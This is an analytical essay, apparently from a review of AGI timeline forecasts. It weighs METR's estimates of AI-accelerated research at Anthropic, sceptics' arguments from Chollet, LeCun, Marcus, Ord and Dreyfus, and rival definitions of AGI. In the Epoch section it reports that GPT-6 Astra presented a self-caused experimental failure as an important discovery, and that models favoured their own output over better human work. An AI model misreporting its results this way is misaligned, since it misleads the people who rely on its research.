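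There is also evidence that judgment still matters. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of AI research, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Patel could answer that companies will get most of their progress from well-defined problems anyway. But some of those problems are still hard for AI. OpenAI reports that its agents fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models efficiently.

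### What caused the acceleration

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely supported METR's report when he first wrote an explanation of it, but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup assumes that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend.

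Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly did not. When researchers become more productive, each has more ideas to test, and a sensible company gives them more chips to test them with. To calculate the effect he uses Greenblatt's version of the research model:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If experimental compute were at twice its trend level, software would improve about 1.37 (2^0.45) times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI. Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50 percent. If AI's share were 50 percent, METR's figure of 1.9 would imply an AI-driven speedup of 1.45, well below the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used in its model.

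AI arguably deserves some credit for that part too, because Anthropic would have had less reason to add the compute if AI had not made its researchers faster. This argument is fair for the past year but supports the forecasts less, because a company can't keep doubling its experimental compute relative to trend without taking chips from training or from customers. Readers also can't tell how far METR had already allowed for the effect, since its reasons for the 80 percent are redacted.

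Tadepalli's other objection concerns the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported. The figure came from polls on the company's internal chat, which people answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. He shows how strange even a smaller figure would be. If AI makes researchers s times as fast, giving up AI would hurt as much as keeping only a fraction k of the company's experimental compute, where

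k = s^(−0.55/0.45)

For a speedup of 7, k is about 0.09, which implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91 percent of its experimental compute than its best AI models. By a similar calculation, he finds that it would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than lose those models. He doubts that many people at the company would agree.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question for its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Setting k at 0.7 in the same equation gives a speedup of about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10 to 12 percent, but he expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

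The two surveys measure slightly different things. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, whereas a twelvefold speedup presumably means compared with working without AI. But GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, close to the start of Anthropic's acceleration, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to what AI has added since. The difference in companies matters more, because OpenAI's figure can't rule out that Anthropic is simply ahead. Still, OpenAI's question is the better one, because people can picture losing a third of their chips much more easily than they can estimate how many times faster they work.

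In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another cause, which is that Anthropic may have been late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. The pace of OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which this technique trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, so each company has sped up once.

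METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI were probably important at first, but it claims that AI has since become the reason the pace stays high. The benchmark data hardly test this claim. nostalgebraist sees a sudden change of slope followed by a roughly straight line, as one would expect from a single new technique. But Cotra's model could produce the same line, because the growing help from AI would offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

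Google's progress is some evidence that AI is not the main cause. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models had caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public benchmarks by November, although Tadepalli had assumed that those two companies' stronger internal models would keep them ahead. If AI assistance now decided who led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the gap between internal models may be wider than the gap between public ones.

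These objections weaken some forecasts more than others. The February 2027 date depends on AI having caused most of the speedup, because only then should the pace keep rising as AI improves. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste, which gives July or September 2027, assumes no further acceleration. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning would therefore not undermine it, as long as the faster pace continued. It is more vulnerable to METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 and to uncertainty about how much research taste a superhuman researcher needs.

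## The case from what current AI methods still lack

Other people who study AI closely expect progress to take much longer. They also take the inside view, but they reason from how the systems work and conclude that current methods lack an essential ability. A late date follows only if that ability is missing and supplying it will take a long time. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical post on the EA Forum, argues that AGI needs fundamental discoveries, that there is no sign anyone is close to making them, and that they could easily take decades.

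The sceptics disagree about what is missing. The AI systems of 2026 have closed some of the proposed gaps and left others open.

### New skills from a few examples

The AI researcher François Chollet turned his objection into a series of tests. He equates intelligence with efficiency at learning new skills, so he puts little weight on exams that a model can pass by recombining patterns from its training data. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles should not help much.

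Chollet thought that making models bigger would not solve such puzzles. According to The Decoder's summary of his view, progress would come from systems that adapt to a problem while working on it, and later from combining deep learning's quick pattern recognition with step-by-step symbolic reasoning. For several years, the scores supported his view. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising step and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison 2024).

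ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, later released harder tests. The contest result below is from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and the latest scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | An earlier score | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best of 15,154 contest entries, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.78% (GPT-5.6, July 2026) | 100% |

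The contest limited how much computing each entry could use, so the second row exaggerates the change. The third row is more surprising. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize expected that even an AI that finished a game would need many more actions than a person. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This prediction failed more clearly than any other in this part of the debate.

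Chollet still seems partly right about the mechanism. The models that passed his tests reason at length about each problem, which is closer to the adaptation he called for than to enlarging GPT-4. Astra also made up a compact notation for the games, with symbols for positions, rules and planned moves. It seems to have acquired something like symbolic reasoning without engineers building it in.

Some evidence also supports his suspicion of test scores. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, gets 94.5 percent on the first test and 78.1 percent on the second, but only 5.81 percent on the third, ARC-AGI-3. That test is harder, but we would also expect a gap this large if developers had prepared their models for the older puzzles.

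ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But the claim that AI can't learn new skills efficiently now needs a new test, and ARC Prize is still working out what that should be.

### Learning on the job

People also remain ahead in some games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. The models know less about the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35 percent of runs on its hardest setting. Top human players win about 95 percent, though they have practiced a great deal.

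Current models cannot practise in the same way. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed after release. The model can use any information it encounters during a session, but afterwards it keeps only what it or someone else saved as notes. An employee may be little use in the first week and indispensable after six months, while the model's weights stay the same over that time.

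Patel doubted that AGI was close mainly because AI could not learn on the job as easily as a person can. In a June 2025 essay, he imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. After every failure, the teacher writes better instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Patel thought no instructions would be good enough, and guessed that AI would not match people at learning on the job until about 2032. That September, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told him that language models were a dead end because they don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.

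ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough test of how much a model can do with notes. Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. So Patel was right that notes lose something, but engineers recovered nearly all of it without changing the weights. In another set-up, where Astra could run code, it built its own tools during a maze game, starting with a route-finder, then adding rules for combat and then a model of the moving guards. That is learning from experience, but over a much shorter period than six months in a job. The objection still stands for long stretches of work, mostly because these tests don't cover them.

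Patel nevertheless moved his date earlier because he came to expect a lot from automated AI research. On this view, AI can speed up research before it can learn on the job, and automated researchers could then discover how to make it learn that way. Someone who replies this way accepts the first premise of the sceptics' argument but disputes the second. The same reply works for any gap that leaves AI able to do AI research, so a sceptic needs to identify a gap that would prevent that research too.

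### The physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language is the wrong place to start. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. LeCun left Meta to build what he calls world models at a new company, AMI Labs.

LeCun attributes the gap to how the two kinds of system learn. A language model learns to predict the next word. This works well for text, code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable. Most of what happens in the world is much less predictable. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a system that tried would waste most of its computation. LeCun wants a system that turns what it sees into a simplified description, predicts how that description will change after each possible action, and picks the action with the best predicted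 result.

He also argues that text carries too little information about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person thousands of lifetimes to read.

At least one of his predictions soon proved wrong. In January 2022 he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table. By the following year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. But describing a push in words is easier than watching a scene and predicting what will happen.

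LeCun's current examples are harder to dismiss. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks in Seoul that October, says he pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although any teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Those few hours don't include the sixteen years the teenager has already spent watching things move. LeCun would agree, since his point is that people learn to drive quickly because they already have a model of the world.

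Humanity's Sixth Sense, a recent benchmark that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 476*, comes closer to measuring the gap. It has 522 questions about what photographs and video clips imply but do not show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People score 93.1 percent, and the best model, again Astra, scores 53.6 percent. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more struck by how well language models do at something many people thought would need a different kind of system. The scores fit both readings, and the trend over the next year should help decide between them. The two most common mistakes, missing a decisive detail and misidentifying an object or person, account for 41 percent of the failures, so a good part of the problem may be in seeing the scene rather than in reasoning about physics.

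LeCun has not changed his mind. In an October interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded". Still, he grants that language models are good at code and mathematics, the skills on which the forecasts of automated AI research depend. Even if he is entirely right about the physical world, his argument gives much clearer reason to expect delays in robots and self-driving cars than in a Superhuman AI Researcher.

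### Reliability and abstraction

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a more general complaint since the 1990s. He thinks neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on others, because they don't learn abstract rules.

In a 1998 paper, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees such examples concludes that the output always equals the input. When he tested the networks on odd numbers, they still put a 0 at the end. They had learned each digit separately, so what they had learned about the other digits didn't carry over to the last one. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, like the x in algebra that can stand for any number, and that engineers should combine neural networks with symbolic programs that have them.

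Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In June 2025 he highlighted an Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks, but a simple rule generates them all. The reasoning models Apple tested solved the puzzle with small stacks but failed completely on larger ones. Critics replied that writing out every move is a poor test, since the same models could write a program to do it.

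LeCun has given a mathematical version of the worry about reliability. If a model makes a fatal error with probability e at each step, the chance that it gets through n steps without one is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With one error per thousand steps, a model would finish 1,000 steps 37 percent of the time and 10,000 steps less than 0.01 percent of the time. But these figures assume that the model never notices a mistake. If it catches and repairs 99 percent of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to one in 100,000 steps, and it finishes 10,000 steps 90 percent of the time.

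Models have become good at catching mistakes when a computer can point them out. OpenAI's AI solved the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for part of the theory behind particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a version in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. One bad step can ruin a proof, so an argument this long should have been out of reach if errors simply piled up.

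Marcus could reply that a neural network working with a symbolic checker is the sort of hybrid he has always recommended. That's fair, but he expected progress to stall without a redesign. Instead, the models have learned to use symbolic tools made for people.

Reliability has also improved on tasks without an automatic checker, but from a low base. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise from 2.5 percent of projects to 15.8 percent, partly because of better software around the models. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Progress on these projects has not stalled, but the best agent still fell short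 on well over half of them.

Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called it "almost" AGI for work done on a computer. Mollick wrote that its weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. This makes them harder to describe and probably harder to test for.

### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tried to identify the remaining weaknesses by testing models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. The models had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

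Epoch then graded the work by the standards it applies to its staff. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

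A score of 82 percent doesn't mean that Epoch could automate 82 percent of the work, because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes, and the criteria that models miss tend to be the hard ones. In October, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. No program would have flagged this as an error, because the code ran and the numbers were correct, but a competent researcher would have been suspicious.

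The November round found similar problems in research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters for recursive self-improvement because a model that can't recognize better research can't be left to decide which research to build on.

The test is small, and one attempt without feedback is a harsh way to judge anyone. The top score also rose 17 points in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable, and Epoch had already dropped one charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. But the test shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still lack the judgment that Epoch expects of its staff. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) likewise gives "No" as the early answer from another Epoch test, InnovationEval.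 These results are consistent with the evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, where people can still notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

### Which questions to ask

Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) makes the most careful argument that judgment is a separate ability. Ord points out that machines have been taking over parts of mathematics for a century, first calculation, then algebraic manipulation, and now proof. He places finding the right questions and opening new fields above proof.

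A machine can't find good mathematical questions by trying every possible one. If each character can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible 80-character lines of text. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰ were a meaningful mathematical statement, a machine that settled a million of those statements every second would need 10⁹⁴ seconds. The last stars will burn out in roughly 10²¹ seconds. Mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions without considering the rest. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do the same.

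He also tries to measure how much of the work is in posing the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits of information to state, the matching yes-or-no question contains 199 of them and the answer adds one. This is neat, but bits are a poor measure of effort. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have worked on the one missing bit for 167 years.

Since Ord wrote, AI has helped settle at least three of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, was settled first, and proofs for Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. These astonishing results show that current methods can do deep mathematics. They don't refute Ord, because people had posed all three problems long before. A proof can also introduce ideas that open a new field, but mathematicians can't judge whether the Yang–Mills proof does so until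 OpenAI releases the written version.

Epoch's results give Ord's distinction some support outside mathematics. In October, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. METR was disappointed with the tests that models designed for it, which also lends the distinction some support.

Ord attributes the gap to the lack of a good measure of whether a question is worth asking. Without one, companies have no benchmark to aim at and no reward to train on. This plausibly explains why proof came first, but it's also a reason to be careful about predicting the date. If a company found even a rough measure, it could train models on it, and progress might be as fast as it was with proofs. Ord says that AI may take over these parts of mathematics "very swiftly".

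### What researchers thought of scaling

Many AI researchers share the belief that current methods lack something. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. In the survey, 76 percent said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

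The question didn't ask about dates, although sceptics often cite this figure against short timelines. A respondent could have thought that AGI needed one more idea and still expected someone to have it by 2028. The survey also predates nearly all of the 2026 results, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

It's not clear whether those results have proved the majority wrong. Companies did scale up, but they also trained models to reason with reinforcement learning, gave them tools and found better ways to preserve their work over long tasks. Someone who counts these as new methods can say that scaling alone was never enough, while someone who sees ordinary engineering can say that the supposed missing ideas arrived on schedule, without a breakthrough that took decades. The speed of these advances matters more for a forecast, because the sceptics' late dates depend on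 missing pieces being slow to find.

### Machines that could never think

An older argument holds that machines can't be generally intelligent at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the best-known version in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most AI programs applied explicit rules to lists of facts. Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work this way, because to apply a rule, a person must know which facts matter in the situation. If another rule picks out those facts, something must determine how to apply that rule, and so on without end.

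Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice, so some things strike them as relevant. A driver notices the child at the kerb without first listing everything in the street. Dreyfus thought this background could not be written down as facts, so no program made of facts and rules could contain it.

Dreyfus's argument was a good criticism of the AI of its time. If it is sound, no rule-based machine will ever become generally intelligent, however much computers improve, but we can't infer from it how long engineers would need to build some other kind of machine that does. Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Dreyfus later accepted that they avoided part of his objection, though he doubted that a machine without a human body and human needs would learn to generalize as people do. His objection then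 became a prediction about what machines can learn without living as people do, rather than a proof that thinking machines are impossible. Researchers can test this prediction, as they can LeCun's.

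## How the definition of general AI changes the forecast

People who argue about when AGI will arrive often define it differently. LeCun looks for an understanding of the physical world, while OpenAI looks for the ability to do valuable work. They could agree about everything AI will be able to do in each of the next twenty years and still give different dates for AGI. In one survey of AI researchers, a change of wording alone moved the forecast date considerably.

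### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They report the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group forecast the full automation of labor, which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

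The combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50 percent chance of the full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later.

Full automation of occupations should, if anything, come before machines can do every task. An occupation consists of tasks, and combining them is itself a task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no single researcher made this mistake. But the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years, so the result is not due to chance in one sample.

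Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. One possible cause is the questions respondents answered just beforehand. The labor group first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They therefore answered with a very hard case in mind, as Kahneman's team would have if it had first been asked to list everything that could delay the textbook. The HLMI group had no such prompt, and it was the only group told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

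In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that "occupation" may suggest physical work more than "task" does, and that some respondents may have forecast actual adoption despite being instructed not to. Physical work can't be the whole explanation, because the occupations respondents expected to be automated last were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or science (77). The misreading about adoption is easier to believe, because Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their RAND study when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

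The format of the answer also affected the forecast. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a stated probability, and others gave the probability of HLMI by a stated year. Answers in the first format put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away.

The 69-year gap therefore reflects how tentative researchers' dates are more than any difference between two kinds of AI. Sceptics can cite 2116 and enthusiasts 2047 from the same survey, though both dates refer to nearly the same event.

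HLMI has been defined in two quite different ways. An older definition, which Sarma and colleagues also quote, requires only that machines carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. This is much less demanding than requiring them to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

### Success in every environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not mention people at all. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they looked at about 70 informal definitions and summed them up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

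intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is any environment that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over all environments whose rewards stay within a fixed bound.

Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. Earning one unit of reward adds 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, to an agent's score in the first environment, and about a millionth in the second. An agent that earns this reward only in the simpler environment therefore scores 1,024 times as high as one that earns it only in the more complex environment.

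*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies that weighting as one of two problems. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. Describing an accountant's office would take a far longer program, so skill at accountancy would barely affect the score. The other problem is that program length depends on the programming language, and the formula doesn't specify which language to use.

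Nobody can calculate K exactly either, so no test result could show that AI had arrived by this measure. The formula ranks agents without marking any score as "general" or "human", so it yields no date. Its main use in forecasting is to discourage people from treating human level as a natural stopping point. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, calls that level "an arbitrary point". If he is right, progress need not pause there, but the formula can't be used to predict how fast AI will pass it.

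### How quickly a system learns

Chollet's definition, efficiency at learning new skills, also avoids a list of human jobs. In simplified form, his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* scores a system on each task by

difficulty of the new situations it handles ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and then averages over many tasks. A chess program that has played a billion games may be very skilled, but the enormous denominator makes its score low.

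Chollet has said that AGI will be here when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By this definition, evidence that AGI has arrived has to be indirect, because after AI passes a test, someone may still think of another kind of task that it finds hard. In 2025 Chollet said he had shortened his estimate from about ten years to about five, which implies AGI around 2030.

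The latest evidence points to rapid progress by his definition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03 percent to 91.25 percent in a year. The winning programs can run offline, so they do not depend on the giant models hosted on companies' servers. On the newer ARC-AGI-3 games, the contest winner scored 72.56 percent.

Whether GPT-6 Astra learns efficiently depends on what counts as experience. If only the time spent in the game counts, it already beats most people, since it needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly all levels of those games. But it had already trained on a vast amount of text, which makes it a very inefficient learner if pretraining counts too. Its 62.7 percent run was also expensive, at $26,000 by ARC Prize's figures. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser, in *AI labs are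 claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people despite having read far less.

Chollet defines AGI by how efficiently it learns new skills. Such a system could pick up AI research like any other skill, so takeoff could follow AGI quickly. Takeoff could also start before AGI, since an inefficient learner with enough training might be good at AI research and little else.

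### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, worth ten points each. Psychologists developed the theory from a century of statistical work on human intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
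|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

General AI arrives when a system scores 100, which is harder than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this score requires mastery of every ability tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower.

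GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. A straight line through the two total scores reaches 100 in early 2029, but this projection is unreliable because 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked were in three abilities where the score had not moved at all. Progress in mathematics is no evidence about when a model will be able to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote only that a full score was "unlikely in the next year", and their project page lists no model newer than GPT-5.

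Another dispute is over what should count as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds, such as giving a model a huge working memory to make up for its inability to store anything permanently. The preserved reasoning behind Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is arguably such a workaround. An employer may not care as long as the work gets done. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect these substitutes to fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, which is the sort of work on which current models have been tested least.

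*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, rates this definition highly because it builds on established tests and states whom the machine must match. The one ambiguity it finds is whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from takeoff more clearly than the other accounts do. They use "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all AI research and development without human input, and they allow that such systems might come before or after AGI. A model with poor hearing and no lasting memory could fail to be AGI by their definition and still automate the research that leads to its successor. Someone could therefore consistently expect takeoff in 2028 and AGI in 2032.

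### Most of the work people pay for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Evidence that AGI has arrived would be AI that outperforms people at more than half of such work, but the definition doesn't specify how to measure that share.

Suppose that computer work makes up 60 percent of all work by value, and that AI outperforms people at 80 percent of it but cannot do physical jobs. AI then outperforms people at 48 percent of all work, so a forecaster who defines AGI as outperforming people at most work would say it has not arrived. A forecaster who counts only computer work would use the 80 percent figure and consider AGI well established. If robots take fifteen years to close the gap, the two forecasters will disagree by fifteen years about when AGI arrived,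 even though they agree about what every machine can do.

For a while, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on this definition. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, describes how their contract changed. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that AGI had arrived. In April 2026, the companies replaced this condition with a fixed end date of 2030. Earlier, they had reportedly considered an even simpler test, AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product can pass that test, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

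The available tests suggest that AI has not met the charter's standard. In November the best agent still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, none of which involve physical work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks.

Some people who define general AI by the work it can do nevertheless give early dates. Elon Musk said in September that AI should be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027. But AI's average performance across the whole economy is the wrong measure for predicting takeoff. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so AI could automate their work long before or long after it outperforms people at most jobs.

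### Many services and no single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that general AI has to be one machine. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a collection of specialized systems that he calls comprehensive AI services. For example, one system translates, another designs circuits and a third checks the design. Together they can do anything people want done, including developing new services. No single system needs general ability or goals of its own.

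On this account, AGI does not arrive on a particular day. A forecaster would measure how many kinds of work the services cover, and how much time and human effort it takes to add another. Drexler gave no date for full coverage, but he expected AI research to be automated piece by piece. Progress could therefore become very fast without any single system redesigning itself as Good's machine does. The improvement would be spread over many tools, and people would choose what to build.

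Developments since 2019 partly support Drexler's view. Companies got much further by training one broad model than by assembling narrow ones, and the same model now translates, writes code and proves theorems. But companies increasingly use such models in teams with separate roles, tools and records, which looks closer to what he described. An essay on 虎嗅网 draws a similar lesson from Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The same model earned both scores, so the essay proposes measuring whole systems, including their memory, tools and permissions.

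Whether a definition of general AI applies to a single model or to several systems working together affects what counts as evidence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that a stronger internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalized and verified. Finding the proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not about whether Astra is an AGI.

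### A typical person or Einstein

Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still work at Google DeepMind, use different thresholds for general AI. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks we would expect a typical person to do. His "full AGI" must cover the whole range of human thought, including its most exceptional achievements. In November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

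Hassabis uses the term AGI only for something close to Legg's full version. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that in 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, by 2028 or 2029. His proposed "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few physicists, let alone typical people, would pass this test.

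It's striking how close the dates are. Legg and Hassabis differ by perhaps a year or two, though one is describing an ordinary mind and the other a mind that includes Einstein's abilities. Their statements are not strictly comparable, because Legg gave a probability and Hassabis an expectation. But people who expect rapid progress should put the two milestones close together. In the simplest case,

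time between milestones = doublings between them × doubling time

Suppose full AGI has to handle tasks 64 times as long as those Minimal AGI can handle, a gap of six doublings. The two milestones are two years apart if the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, and thirty years apart if it doubles every five years. The 64 is only an illustration, and a task such as discovering general relativity is probably not just a longer version of ordinary work.

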